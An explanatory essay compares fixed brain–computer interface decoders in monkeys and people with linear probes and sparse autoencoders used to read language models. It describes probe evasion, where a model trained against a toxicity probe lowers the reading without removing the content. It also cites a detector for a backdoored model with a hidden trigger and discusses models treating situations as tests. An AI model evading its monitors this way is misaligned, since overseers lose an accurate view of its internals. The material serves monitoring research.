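# Whether Fixed Readouts Keep Their Meaning When the Systems They Read Adapt

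## What a fixed readout is and what it means for it to stay meaningful

A readout is a rule that turns the internal activity of a brain or an artificial neural network into something people can use or understand. One readout might turn the firing of neurons in the motor cortex into the speed of a cursor on a screen. Another might turn the numbers inside a language model as it processes a sentence into a score for how likely the sentence is to be false. Somebody first has to calibrate the readout by collecting activity at moments when they know, or think they know, what the person intended or what the text contained, and fitting the rule to those pairs. A readout is fixed if nobody changes its parameters afterwards.

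Brains and networks, however, keep learning. A person practises with the cursor, or a company trains its model further. Activity that accompanied one intention or concept at calibration may later accompany a different one, but the fixed rule will still produce numbers. Neuroscientists met this problem in brain–computer interfaces, and people who monitor AI systems now face a version of it.

### From electrodes to a cursor

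A brain–computer interface (BCI) is a device that records neural activity and uses it to control something. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe one that a man paralysed by ALS used at home for more than 3,800 hours, both to speak and to move a cursor. Surgeons placed four grids of 64 electrodes in his motor cortex. When a neuron near an electrode fires, the voltage there dips sharply, and the software counts a spike each time the dip passes a threshold. Counting spikes over a short interval gives a firing rate. The later version of his cursor control uses a related measure, the power of the signal in the frequency band where spikes occur, averaged over 10 milliseconds. The system therefore produces a new activity pattern a hundred times a second, which is a list of 256 numbers, one per electrode.

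In a BCI, the readout is the decoder, which turns a pattern of neural activity into a command, here the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocity. To fit the decoder, engineers need examples in which they know the intended movement, but nobody can observe an intention directly. If the subject can move an arm, engineers usually record real movements alongside the neural activity and compute weights that link the two, according to the review *Brain computer interface learning*. For paralysed users, who can't provide these movements, *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model* lists alternatives. The user can watch, imagine or attempt movements on cue, or engineers can estimate the intention from moment to moment while the user is already controlling the cursor.

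Card and colleagues estimated the man's intended movement from targets on the screen. Their fitting procedure assumes that he always meant to move the cursor straight to the target and hold it still once it got there. These assumptions are sensible, but any meaning the decoder's output has depends on them.

Once the decoder has its weights, the user watches the cursor, notices where it goes wrong and adjusts. Engineers seldom leave the weights unchanged for long. The man's first cursor decoder was linear, and he recalibrated it every day, which took about 17 minutes on average. Its replacement was a small recurrent neural network trained on up to 44 earlier sessions. The daily routine left the network's weights unchanged but still updated the averages used to rescale its inputs. That update is a mild form of recalibration, a term that covers both refitting a readout and realigning the activity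 fed to it.

### What a linear readout ignores

The simplest decoders are linear. Write x for the activity pattern, a list of n numbers, and y for the d outputs. The decoder is then a table of weights W with d rows and n columns, and

y = Wx.

Each output is a weighted sum of the recorded activity. Take three units and one output, with weights 1, 1 and −1:

y = x1 + x2 − x3.

The pattern (4, 2, 1) gives y = 4 + 2 − 1 = 5, and so do (2, 4, 1) and (3, 3, 1). If y is the speed of a cursor, all three patterns move it identically, so someone who sees only the cursor can't tell which one occurred.

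The difference between the first two patterns is (2, −2, 0), and the readout gives 0 for it. The set of all changes for which the readout gives 0 is its null space. Here the null space has two dimensions. y stays the same if x1 rises and x2 falls by the same amount, if x1 and x3 rise by the same amount, or if these changes are combined. A change alters y only if it has a component along (1, 1, −1). Any pattern therefore splits into a part that determines y and a part that doesn't affect it. For (4, 2, 1), the first part is (5/3, 5/3, −5/3), for which the readout gives 5, and the second is (7/3, 1/3, 8/3), for which it gives 0.

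In general, n recorded neurons driving d independent outputs leave a null space of n − d dimensions. *Advancing brain-machine interfaces* notes that with many neurons, most random noise falls in the null space and never disturbs the cursor. The review adds that some of what looks like noise there may reflect other signals that the same neurons encode.

A decoder can't register null-space activity, but in motor cortex, at least, that activity is not free to vary. *Constraints on neural redundancy* (Hennig, Golub and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which three rhesus monkeys moved a cursor through a decoder reading 85 to 94 neural units. The population's activity mostly stayed within a space of about ten dimensions, called its intrinsic manifold. Two of those dimensions drove the cursor and the other eight, the null space, did not. The researchers tested several ways of predicting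 the activity in those eight. Predictions that assumed the brain uses the fewest spikes possible missed the observed distributions by 73%, on a scale where 100% is a complete mismatch. Predictions that assumed the eight dimensions vary independently of the other two also did badly. The researchers could predict the data by assuming that particular activity in the two dimensions that moved the cursor tended to bring particular activity in the other eight. The experiments don't show whether the same holds for an artificial network.

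### Probes and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own long list of numbers, called its activations, which is the model's counterpart of an activity pattern. Researchers can record all these numbers exactly. In the brain, an electrode picks up only nearby neurons, and its signal can change over months for reasons unrelated to learning. When a BCI decoder gets worse, the cause may therefore be a change in the brain or in the recording, while researchers studying a language model can rule out the recording.

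The commonest readout for a language model is a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from the activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced it as a way of studying what the layers in the middle of a network do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the general form

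ŷ = g(Wx + b),

where b is a constant and g converts the raw score into a prediction, for instance a probability. Apart from g and b this is the BCI decoder again, and it has the same kind of null space. Researchers fit W and b on activations whose correct labels they already have. One example, described in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), is a truth probe by Bürger and colleagues. They recorded activations while Llama-3-8B, a small open model, processed true and false statements. With some preliminary processing, a linear classifier on layer 12 told the two apart with 94% accuracy. In later layers the information was either gone or no longer linearly separable, so a probe's success is always success at a particular place in a particular model.

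A probe's accuracy shows that a property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses the property, or even that the probe detects the property itself rather than something that usually accompanies it. One check for use, which Barez and colleagues call amnesic probing, relies on the null space. The researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction, which in the three-unit example turns (4, 2, 1) into (7/3, 1/3, 8/3), and then runs the rest of the model. If the model performs worse, the removed part mattered, but if nothing changes, the result is ambiguous because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

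A probe needs someone to choose the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units at a time. The version used by Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, works in two steps:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

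First, the encoder computes a score for each of its units, called latents, and the TopK rule sets all but the k largest scores to zero. Then the decoder, which is unrelated to a BCI decoder, gives each latent a direction in activation space and adds up the directions of the active latents, weighted by their scores. The sum, x̂, is the reconstruction. Chen and colleagues trained an SAE for the model Gemma-2-2B with 18,432 latents, of which 64 could be active for any one token.

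At this stage a latent is an unlabeled number with a direction attached. People, or more often automated pipelines, label it by collecting the inputs on which it is most active and inferring what they have in common, such as legal language or the names of rivers. All the directions and their labels together make up a dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat each label as a hypothesis, and consider it weakly supported if the only evidence is a selection of strongly activating examples. A better test is to use the label to predict when the latent will be active on new text, including text chosen because it almost fits the label.

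It is also hard to interpret a latent's failure to activate. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for words starting with S that fails to activate on "short" because a more specific latent for "short" activates instead. Retraining the same SAE from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of the latents. So a label applies to one latent in one dictionary, and it would be a mistake to treat the dictionary as a list of the model's own concepts.

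The reconstruction is never perfect. What it leaves out is the reconstruction error,

e = x − x̂,

and it plays much the same role for an SAE that the null space plays for a linear readout. The three-unit example makes the link plain. Let a dictionary hold the single direction (1, 1, −1). The best it can do with (4, 2, 1) is (5/3, 5/3, −5/3), and the error is (7/3, 1/3, 8/3), exactly the part that the linear readout ignores. In a real SAE things are less tidy, since it has more latents than the activation has dimensions and very little would escape all of them at once. The loss comes from the TopK rule. As long as the same 64 latents stay on top, any change in the activations that leaves their 64 scores alone goes entirely into the error. Nor is the error a matter of rounding. Chen and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4, by now an old model, in which replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions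 made its predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Working, keeping its meaning, and missing something

"Does the readout still work?" sounds like one question, but people who ask it about a system that has been learning may want to know any of three things:

- Does the readout still do its job? The cursor should reach its targets, and a monitor should separate harmful text from harmless text.
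- Does its value still go with the thing it indicated at calibration?
- Does the activity now carry something the readout does not register?

The answers can differ, as an example with the three-unit readout shows. Suppose that at calibration the pattern (3, 3, 1), which gives a reading of 5, occurred with an intention to move the arm right at speed 5, and the pattern (1, 1, 2), which gives a reading of 0, occurred with rest.

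Suppose the first pattern becomes unsteady, so that the same intention sometimes produces (4, 4, 0) and sometimes (2, 2, 2). The readings are now 8 and 2. On average they still match the intention, and nothing has changed in the null space, because the scatter lies entirely along (1, 1, −1). The readout has kept its meaning, but it no longer controls the cursor well. The cursor lurches and stalls, and the user misses small targets.

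How well a real decoder works also depends on what it is used for. *Principled BCI Decoder Design* reports that the decoder that best predicts intended movements in the calibration data is not always the one people can control best. When Card and colleagues changed the speed settings of their participant's decoder, he got better at stopping on small buttons, but his results on the calibration task, which had larger targets, did not reflect the improvement.

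Now suppose the two original patterns stay the same, but the user finds that thinking about the cursor, without thinking about the arm, also produces (3, 3, 1), and he comes to rely on that. The cursor goes where he wants and the units produce no new patterns, but a reading of 5 is no longer evidence of an intended arm movement. Neuroscientists call this kind of learning reassociation: the set of patterns stays the same, but the patterns become associated with different intentions.

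Something of the sort may have happened to Card and colleagues' participant. They first told him to attempt to move his right hand as if it held a mouse. Over time, he reported, he stopped thinking about moving and relied on "intuition". His report is suggestive but isn't a test, because he was recalibrating throughout and the paper does not compare his activity under the two strategies. Whether the decoder's meaning changed also depends on what it was supposed to indicate. Its meaning changed if it was supposed to indicate an intended arm movement, but not if it was supposed to indicate where he wanted the cursor to go. Anyone checking whether a readout has kept its meaning therefore has to settle what that meaning was before looking at the result.

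A probe's high score shows that it separates two classes, but not necessarily that it measures the property it was built to detect. Barez and colleagues describe an example from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who studied a language model trained to misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appeared in its input. They built a detector from the difference between the model's activations when it answered "yes" and when it answered "no" to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The detector distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.99, where 1.0 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. This doesn't establish that it measured danger. MacDiarmid and colleagues themselves suggested that the activations for the two kinds of input were so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

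The remaining failure leaves both the job and the meaning intact, but the activity comes to carry a distinction that y cannot show. After learning, an intention of speed 5 produces (4, 2, 1) in one circumstance and (2, 4, 1) in another. Both correctly read 5, but x1 − x2 is now 2 in the first case and −2 in the second. The distinction might be harmless, such as tiredness in a BCI user, or it might matter, such as whether an AI model treats its situation as a test. Detecting it requires a different readout, such as x1 − x2, and preferably a held-out one, meaning one not used in training. It also requires a comparison with the activity at calibration, because the null space was never empty and only a change in it is evidence of a new distinction.

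In practice the failures often occur together. If the pattern for speed 5 changes from (3, 3, 1) to (1, 3, 3), the reading drops to 1, and the readout neither does its job nor indicates what it used to. Representational drift of this kind, a change in the activity that accompanies an unchanged behaviour or concept, is common in networks during training. Barez and colleagues report that a probe or SAE trained at one point in a model's training degrades when applied at another, and that the parts of a network that carry out a procedure can change while the procedure persists. A newly fitted probe may then work well. Its success shows that the information is still in the activations, but doesn't fix the old probe still running in the monitor.

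### How a readout can enter into learning

How much of this to expect depends on how the readout is involved in the learning. In the least involved case, the readout only measures the system, which learns from other signals and would learn the same way without the readout. Learning then creates no pressure to make the readout inaccurate or to keep it accurate, so any change in its accuracy is a side effect.

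Developers can also use a readout as part of the training signal, for example by adding a penalty whenever a probe for toxic language gives a high reading. In the three-unit example, the penalty pushes activity only along (1, 1, −1), the direction that changes y. Suppose x1 and x2 carry the toxic content. The model can lower a reading of 5 to 0 by removing that content, which is what the developers want. It can also reach 0 by raising x3 from 1 to 6, which moves activity from (3, 3, 1) to (3, 3, 6) and leaves x1 and x2 unchanged. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) describes this second outcome, probe evasion, as a central concern about training on internal activity, and examines whether it is inevitable.

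The coupling is tightest when the system must act through the readout. The cursor responds only to y, so the recorded activity affects success only through y. This puts strong pressure on the activity to make the readout work, but no pressure on the user to produce a 5 the same way as at calibration, and the task gives no feedback about the null space. We should therefore expect such a readout to keep working more reliably than it keeps its meaning. In Ganguly and Carmena (2009), *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, a monkey even mastered a decoder with shuffled weights that could not predict its arm movements. Language models can be put in a similar position. Chen and colleagues placed a frozen SAE in the middle of a model, so that the later layers received only its reconstructions, and trained the model around it.

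The line between observing and training is blurry. If a company uses a monitor's readings to decide which of several trained models to release, the readings have influenced the outcome even though training included no penalty based on them. Still, most AI monitors today fall on the observing side. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how probes began as a diagnostic for frozen models and became active safety monitors, which flag high-stakes conversations or signs of deception using less computation than a second language model would. In one of its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, lists large-scale monitoring of internal activations during reinforcement learning among its analyses. Feeding such readings back into training is rarer. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* (2026), the interpretability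 researcher Neel Nanda defends research on it as a long-term bet, but thinks it would be "a massive pain" to fit into the way companies now train their leading models.

A BCI user, by contrast, acts through the decoder, so whether results from one field apply to the other has to be argued case by case. A monkey that masters an unchanging decoder gets constant feedback through it and can correct its errors, whereas a language model in ordinary fine-tuning gets no feedback from the probe that reads it. The monkey's success is therefore poor evidence that the probe will keep working, and a probe's failure after fine-tuning is little evidence that a practised BCI user would lose control of a cursor. Even a model trained to work through a frozen dictionary, the closest parallel, learns differently from the monkey, because its training procedure calculates how each activation should change to reduce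 the error, while the monkey has to find out by trial and error.

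## Monkeys given one unchanging decoder

In most early BCI experiments, researchers refitted the decoder at the start of each day and recorded from a somewhat different set of neurons each time. The animals improved over weeks, but researchers couldn't tell whether they were getting better at one skill or relearning a slightly different one each day. Ganguly and Carmena instead fitted a decoder once, kept its weights fixed for up to 19 days, and fed it only neurons they could track the whole time.

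### Nineteen days with the same weights

Two male rhesus monkeys, P and R, first learned a reaching task with one arm in a robotic exoskeleton that confined the arm to the horizontal plane. The monkey started each trial by holding a cursor on a central target. It then had to move the cursor to one of eight targets spaced around a circle 14 centimetres across, and got a drink if it succeeded. For brain control, the researchers took the arm out of the exoskeleton, restrained it, and let neural activity move the cursor instead. A trial failed if the cursor didn't reach the target within 10 seconds.

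Luck contributed very little to the monkeys' performance. When the researchers switched the screen off and let spontaneous activity drive the cursor, the cursor started a trial about once every two minutes and completed one about once every ten minutes. A monkey working at the task started between three and ten trials a minute.

The electrodes picked up 75 to 100 clearly separable neurons a day, but only a small group could be identified as the same from week to week. The researchers chose their neurons from this group, 15 in monkey P and 10 in monkey R. To confirm that each neuron was the same one, they compared its spike shape and the distribution of intervals between its spikes across days, and periodically checked that its firing still corresponded to the same arm movements. This selection makes recording drift an unlikely explanation for the later results. It also makes them a favourable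 case, because the neurons were chosen for their stability.

The decoder came from ten minutes of ordinary reaching. Linear regression found the weights that best predicted the angles of the shoulder and the elbow from recent spikes. For each joint,

X(t) = b + Σ a_ui N_i(t − u),

where N_i is the spike count of neuron i in a 100-millisecond bin, u runs over ten successive bins, and a_ui is the weight on neuron i at lag u. The sum runs over all neurons and all lags. With 15 neurons that makes 150 weights per joint, covering about a second of activity. The computer converted the two angles into a cursor position ten times a second. Since the decoder set the cursor's position, not its velocity, the monkey couldn't stop the cursor by returning to one resting pattern. Holding it in a different place took a different pattern.

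Both monkeys got steadily more accurate and faster. Their cursor paths meandered at first but became more direct, and the average path to each target became much the same from day to day, although it didn't have to be straight and often wasn't. Monkey P's performance levelled off after day 8. By then it could control the cursor accurately within the first five minutes of a session, which suggests that it was recalling a skill rather than relearning it. When the researchers varied the starting point unpredictably, the monkey had to produce paths it had never practised, but it still got more than 85% of trials right without much extra training.

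To see what the neurons were doing, the researchers measured how each one's firing rate varied with the direction of the target. Neurons in motor cortex typically fire fastest for one direction, called the preferred direction, and progressively less for directions further from it. The researchers fitted a curve

f(θ) = B1 + B2 sin θ + B3 cos θ

to each neuron, where θ is the target's angle. The peak of the curve gives the preferred direction, and the distance from peak to trough gives the depth of modulation, meaning how strongly the neuron distinguishes between directions.

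From day 9 to day 19, 14 of monkey P's 15 neurons showed no significant change in preferred direction. The researchers also combined each day's tuning curves into what they called a map, and correlated the maps from different days. In both monkeys, the maps became more alike as performance improved and stopped changing at about the time performance did. The final maps differed from the initial ones. Over the experiment, average firing rate rose in seven of monkey P's 15 neurons and fell in one, and it rose in six of monkey R's ten. Depth of modulation increased in seven of monkey P's neurons and five of monkey R's.

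Once a monkey was more than 95% accurate, the researchers disconnected neurons at random for ten minutes at a time. Losing three neurons cut accuracy by more than half, and successful trials took 5.3 seconds instead of 2.5. Ganguly and Carmena reasonably infer that the whole group was involved in control, but the decoder partly explains the decline in performance. The researchers did not refit the remaining weights, so disconnecting a neuron removed its usual contribution to the sum and displaced the cursor, regardless of how much the neuron had to do with the monkey's aim.

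### A decoder that predicted nothing

These results may simply mean that the decoder was a good measure of intended arm movement from the start and the monkey learned to produce cleaner signals. To test how far the learning could go, Ganguly and Carmena built a decoder that was a poor measure of arm movement. They fitted weights to monkey P's arm movements as before, this time with 41 neurons, then randomly reassigned them so that each neuron received the set of ten weights that regression had found for another neuron. When applied to recordings of real reaching, the shuffled decoder could not reliably predict the limb's position.

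The monkey mastered this decoder within days. From day 3 to day 8 it got 94% of trials right and took 2.5 seconds on average to reach a target, about as long as with an ordinary decoder. The neurons' tuning also settled into a stable map.

The shuffled decoder's output had no meaning when the monkey started using it. A few days later, on nearly every trial, the output showed which target the monkey was trying to reach. The decoder's weights had not changed, so the output must have acquired this meaning entirely through changes in the monkey's activity as it learned.

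Success at the task is therefore poor evidence of how a decoder was made or what it first measured. An observer on day 8 could not have told from the score whether the weights had been fitted to arm movements or scrambled.

The neurons also kept their old relation to the arm. The researchers continued to record manual sessions, and they show nine neurons from the group of 41 whose preferred directions during real reaching did not change significantly over eight days. The shuffled decoder's output therefore indicated a goal while the monkey was steering the cursor with its brain, but if someone had run the same weights on the neurons during an arm movement, the output should have been as uninformative as on the first day.

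Experiments with single neurons gave similar results. Moritz and Fetz (2011), in *Volitional control of single cortical neurons in a brain–machine interface*, gave two monkeys visual feedback about the firing of one cell at a time. The monkeys could use arbitrarily chosen cells to move a cursor, regardless of the direction of movement each cell was tuned to. But monkeys may not be able to learn every decoder. Later experiments, in which researchers chose the new decoder more deliberately, found limits on the patterns of neural activity that monkeys can learn to produce in a short time.

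### When an equally good decoder fails

Monkeys can learn to use scrambled weights, but switching to slightly different, sensible weights disrupted their performance in the short run. Ganguly and Carmena recorded a new session of reaching, fitted a new decoder to the same neurons, and substituted it without warning in blocks of about 20 minutes. The new decoder could predict arm movements as well as the old one, yet performance dropped significantly. Performance quickly recovered when they restored the old decoder. They found the same result in four such experiments across the two monkeys.

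Two decoders can predict arm movements equally well but move the cursor differently, because neurons tend to fire together. Suppose two neurons always fire equally during arm movements. Any division of the weight between them then fits the data equally well, so y = 2x1 fits exactly as well as y = 2x2. If the monkey practises with y = 2x1, it may come to rely on the pattern (3, 1), which gives 6. With y = 2x2 swapped in, the same pattern gives 2 and the cursor stops short. The two decoders still match on arm movements, since (3, 3) gives 6 with either. Real neurons are never matched this perfectly, but fitting a regression to their activity involves a milder form of the same ambiguity, and small day-to-day differences in the data can shift weight from one neuron to another. Two readouts that were indistinguishable at calibration may therefore stop being interchangeable once the system has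 learned to use one of them.

The researchers then gave a monkey a newly fitted decoder every day, with sessions of one to two hours to adapt to it. Performance varied more from day to day, and the tuning maps did not converge during the experiment. In this case, recalibration interfered with learning. Ganguly and Carmena acknowledge that refitting does much less harm if the electrodes pick up entirely new neurons each day. Experiments in which the classifier adapts along with a human user raise further considerations.

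A monkey can also learn a second decoder and still use the first. After monkey P had practised for 19 days with its original decoder, the researchers introduced another that read the same 15 neurons. The new decoder's weights differed significantly from the original's for four neurons at the elbow and seven at the shoulder. The monkey used both decoders every day, and the colour of the targets showed which one was connected. By the fourth day it got 97.5% of trials right with one and 99% with the other. Nine of the 15 neurons had significantly different tuning under the two decoders. Maps recorded with the old decoder still resembled the earlier ones, with an average correlation of 0.86, but maps recorded with the new decoder correlated with the earlier ones at only 0.3.

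An observer who had worked out from the old decoder how each neuron's firing related to the monkey's goal would often have been wrong a few minutes later, even though the same monkey was aiming at the same target. To interpret the neurons, the observer would also have needed to know which decoder was connected.

### How much of the tuning the decoder itself creates

These conclusions about maps rest on preferred directions, and a preferred direction is a slippery thing to measure when the neurons are themselves moving the cursor. Mikhail Lebedev (2017), a neuroscientist at Duke University, made this case in a commentary on the experiment. Take a simplified decoder with no time lags, and one neuron with firing rate N. The cursor's coordinates are

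x = aN + contribution of the other neurons

y = bN + contribution of the other neurons.

Each extra spike from the neuron pushes the cursor in the direction (a, b), which is set by the neuron's decoder weights. If the neuron fires independently of the rest, an experimenter who sorts its firing rates by where the cursor went will find that it "prefers" (a, b), even if it fires at random. In this case the apparent preference comes from the weights rather than the brain.

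Neurons usually do fire together to some extent, which complicates the picture. Lebedev takes two neurons whose rates are related by N2 = K·N1 + noise, and derives their preferred directions as

neuron 1: [a1 + K·a2, b1 + K·b2]

neuron 2: [a1/K + a2, b1/K + b2].

Suppose neuron 1 pushes the cursor right, with weights (1, 0), and neuron 2 pushes it up, with weights (0, 1). If K is 1, both neurons appear to have the preferred direction (1, 1), or 45 degrees. If K rises to 2, neuron 1's preferred direction becomes (1, 2) and neuron 2's becomes (1/2, 1), which are both about 63 degrees. Both have rotated by about 18 degrees, although the decoder is fixed, because one neuron now fires more strongly when the other does. When one neuron's contribution is much larger than the other's, both neurons' preferred directions are close to the direction in which the larger contributor pushes. Lebedev suggests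 that this may be why earlier studies found so many neurons with similar preferred directions under brain control.

Tuning can change under a fixed decoder, as Ganguly and Carmena reported, but this doesn't necessarily mean that individual neurons took on new roles. A shift in the correlations between neurons would be enough to change tuning. The higher firing rates seen in both monkeys might also be enough, because they could alter the posture of the simulated arm, which affects the direction a given change of joint angle moves the cursor.

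The objection applies most directly to tuning measured against the cursor's actual path. Ganguly and Carmena also measured tuning against the target. The computer picks the target, so random firing has no systematic relation to it unless the analysis keeps only the trials that happened to succeed. But this second measurement only partly addresses the objection, because once a monkey reliably reaches its targets, the target and cursor directions are nearly the same, and the decoder's weights affect both measurements.

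Lebedev also objects that the tuning analyses used different time windows from the decoder. The decoder combined ten bins of 100 milliseconds, whereas the analyses used a window of either 200 milliseconds or 2 seconds. The short window covers a fifth of the activity that determined the cursor's position at any moment. The long one covers a convoluted path early in training and a nearly straight one at the end, so the early and late tuning measurements are not comparable. Ganguly and Carmena did not publish the decoder's weights, so readers cannot calculate the preferred directions it would have imposed. Lebedev recommends measuring tuning separately at each lag and comparing it with the weights, tracking the correlations between neurons, or using a decoder with one lag.

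Another, more mundane possibility is that the monkeys pressed against the arm restraint in different directions, and the neural activity that accompanied the effort moved the cursor. Ganguly and Carmena recorded video and the electrical activity of muscles in some sessions and reported that neither monkey moved its arm, but Lebedev points out that they showed no muscle data that would rule out small, directional contractions. Pressing could also have worked with a shuffled decoder, although Ganguly and Carmena argue that a monkey could hardly have relied on movement to master a decoder with no relation to it. If pressing left reliably produced one pattern of activity and pressing forward another, each would still send the cursor somewhere under the shuffled weights, and the monkey could have learned which push went with which target.

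Lebedev finds the study "very convincing" on the monkeys' ability to learn control with a fixed decoder, but less so on how their neurons did it. That division seems right. The success rates and times came from the cursor, so they don't depend on how anyone measures tuning. Neither do the mastery of shuffled weights, the drop in performance after a substitution, or the recovery when the old decoder returned. Covert pushing would change what the monkey did to produce the patterns, but not the point about meaning, because the shuffled decoder's output would still have gone from uninformative to informative without any change in its weights.

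The maps deserve more caution because new weights would by themselves produce somewhat different preferred directions. The correlation of 0.3 between the new decoder's maps and the old ones is therefore not clean evidence that the cortex had stored a second map. The failure of the maps to settle under daily refitting has the same problem. But the original weights stayed the same from day 1 to day 19, so they can't explain why the map on day 3 differed from the later ones. Something about the neurons' joint activity changed and then stopped changing. It could have kept changing, because 15 neurons feeding two joint angles leave a large null space, in which activity can vary without affecting the decoder's output.

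### Neurons that the decoder did not read

The monkeys' electrodes recorded many more neurons than the decoder used. Researchers call the neurons that feed the decoder "direct" and the others "indirect". An indirect neuron in effect has a weight of zero, so its activity lies in the null space of a readout defined over all the recorded neurons. Researchers can therefore use the indirect neurons to study how far learning spreads beyond the activity that moves the cursor.

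Ganguly, Dimitrov and colleagues (2011), in *Reversible large-scale modification of cortical networks during neuroprosthetic control*, found widespread changes in neural tuning as monkeys became proficient. Preferred directions changed in both direct neurons, which fed the decoder, and indirect neurons, which did not, but the indirect neurons' modulation fell relative to that of the direct ones. According to a 2015 reader's summary of the paper, this difference was absent during initial learning and did not come from any systematic change in average firing rates. When the monkeys switched from arm movement to brain control and back across a series of sessions, the depth of modulation changed and then returned to its original level. The changes were stable from day to day.

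Lebedev's equations apply to the indirect neurons too. Setting a1 and b1 to zero gives neuron 1 a preferred direction of [K·a2, K·b2], which is the direction of its direct neighbour. A neuron with no influence on the cursor can look tuned just because it fires along with one that has some, and its tuning can shift when its neighbours' does. The changed preferred directions are therefore weak evidence that indirect neurons took on a separate role. The relative fall in their modulation is more informative, because the decoder's weights were constant and can't explain a difference that appeared only with practice.

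In *Selective modulation of cortical population dynamics during neuroprosthetic skill learning*, Zippi, You and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the recordings from the 2009 experiment without using preferred directions. Monkey P had 15 direct neurons and between 29 and 69 indirect neurons, depending on the stage of the experiment. Monkey R had 10 direct neurons and between 87 and 187 indirect ones. Of the indirect neurons, 17 in monkey P and 14 in monkey R stayed identifiable throughout. The researchers divided the first 2,250 trials into 15 blocks of 150 and compared the first seven blocks with the last seven.

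Firing rates became more variable in both kinds of neuron. To find out whether the neurons were varying together, the researchers used factor analysis, which splits each neuron's variance into a part it shares with other neurons and a part private to it. Their measure of coordination is

SOT = total shared variance / total variance,

summed over all the neurons. If the shared part comes to 3 and the private part to 1, SOT is 0.75. It rose in both monkeys, and the activity of the stably recorded neurons came to occupy fewer dimensions. When Zippi and colleagues divided the increase between the two groups, the direct neurons' share of coordinated variance grew in monkey P and the indirect neurons' did not. Monkey R, with fewer direct neurons, showed the same tendency, but it fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.084).

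An indirect neuron's distance from the direct ones also seemed to matter. In monkey P, indirect neurons recorded on the same electrodes as direct neurons became more coordinated, while those on other electrodes became less coordinated. The nearby group had only 7 to 14 neurons, and monkey R had too few nearby neurons to repeat the comparison. Other experiments have given mixed results on indirect neurons, and some found no change in them.

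The researchers also asked whether the neurons' patterns of joint activity stayed the same. For each block, they found the low-dimensional space that held the shared variance and compared it with the space from the first block, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The space shifted for both groups, but more for the direct neurons than for the neurons that the decoder never read. The further a group's space had shifted from the first block, the better the monkey was performing.

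None of these measures uses the direction of the cursor, so the decoder's weights can't artificially produce them as they can a preferred direction. The reanalysis uses the same two animals and the same sessions, so it doesn't settle the question of hidden muscle activity. Zippi and colleagues say that the monkeys moved very little, but acknowledge that some behavioural strategy may explain the changes. Greater variability could also reflect arousal or engagement rather than a search for better patterns.

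Monkey P alternated between its old and new decoders on four days. From one block to the next, changes in the variability of the direct neurons had a correlation of 0.82 with changes in the variability of the stable indirect neurons. Swapping the weights on 15 neurons was thus accompanied by changes in neurons that had no weights. The data cover only eight blocks from one animal, so it is unclear whether the two groups would have continued to change together with longer practice.

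## Monkeys whose decoder was changed to see how their neurons would adapt

Ganguly and Carmena's monkey learned to steer with scrambled decoder weights in a few days. This leaves open whether a monkey could learn any decoder, and what its neurons do differently after it learns a new one. To study both questions, a group at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University deliberately changed the decoder. They gave a monkey a decoder that suited it, switched without warning to one that required a particular kind of adaptation, and switched back later the same day.

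The decoder the researchers removed matters as much here as the one that replaced it. The removed decoder's weights stayed the same and the same electrodes could still supply its input, so the researchers could calculate what it would have done with activity the monkey produced for another purpose. It was much like a monitor calibrated before the system it reads learned something else.

### Changes inside and outside the usual patterns

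Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, recorded from two male rhesus monkeys, J and L, each with 96 electrodes in the arm region of primary motor cortex. Each day, 85 to 91 electrodes gave usable signals. The researchers pooled all the spikes from each electrode, so one "unit" in these experiments is one electrode and may combine several neurons. The monkey had 7.5 seconds to move a cursor from the centre of the screen to one of eight targets, which took about one second with a decoder that suited it.

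Activity stays near the intrinsic manifold because the firing rates of neurons that share inputs or connect to one another tend to rise and fall together. At the start of each day, the researchers used factor analysis on 80 trials to find the ten dimensions that captured most of this shared variation. They chose ten partly for convenience. The best estimate of the number of dimensions ranged from 4 to 16 across days, but on 78 of 88 days a ten-dimensional model fitted nearly as well as the best one.

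The decoder worked in two steps, repeated every 45 milliseconds. It reduced the list of spike counts u to ten numbers z, one for each dimension of the manifold, and then used a Kalman filter, which blends new evidence with the previous estimate, to turn those ten numbers into a cursor velocity v:

z_t = F u_t

v_t = A v_(t−1) + B z_t + c.

F has ten rows and about 90 columns, and B has two rows and ten columns. The researchers could change the decoder at either step. In what they called a within-manifold change, they shuffled the ten entries of z before they reached B, so the population's usual patterns still moved the cursor, but in different directions. In an outside-manifold change, they shuffled the entries of u before they reached F. The decoder then treated one unit's spikes as another's, and the monkey could use it well only by producing combinations of activity that its neurons did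 not normally produce.

A three-unit example shows the difference between within-manifold and outside-manifold changes. Suppose units 1 and 2 always fire equally, so every pattern has the form (a, a, b), and the familiar decoder is y = x1 + x2, which gives 2a. Replacing it with y = 2x3 is a within-manifold change. The output is now 2b, which the monkey can already raise and lower. Replacing it with y = x1 − x2 is an outside-manifold change. Every pattern the monkey can already make now gives 0, so the cursor won't move until the monkey learns to make units 1 and 2 fire differently. The real outside-manifold decoders were less extreme and still let the monkey move the cursor, though badly.

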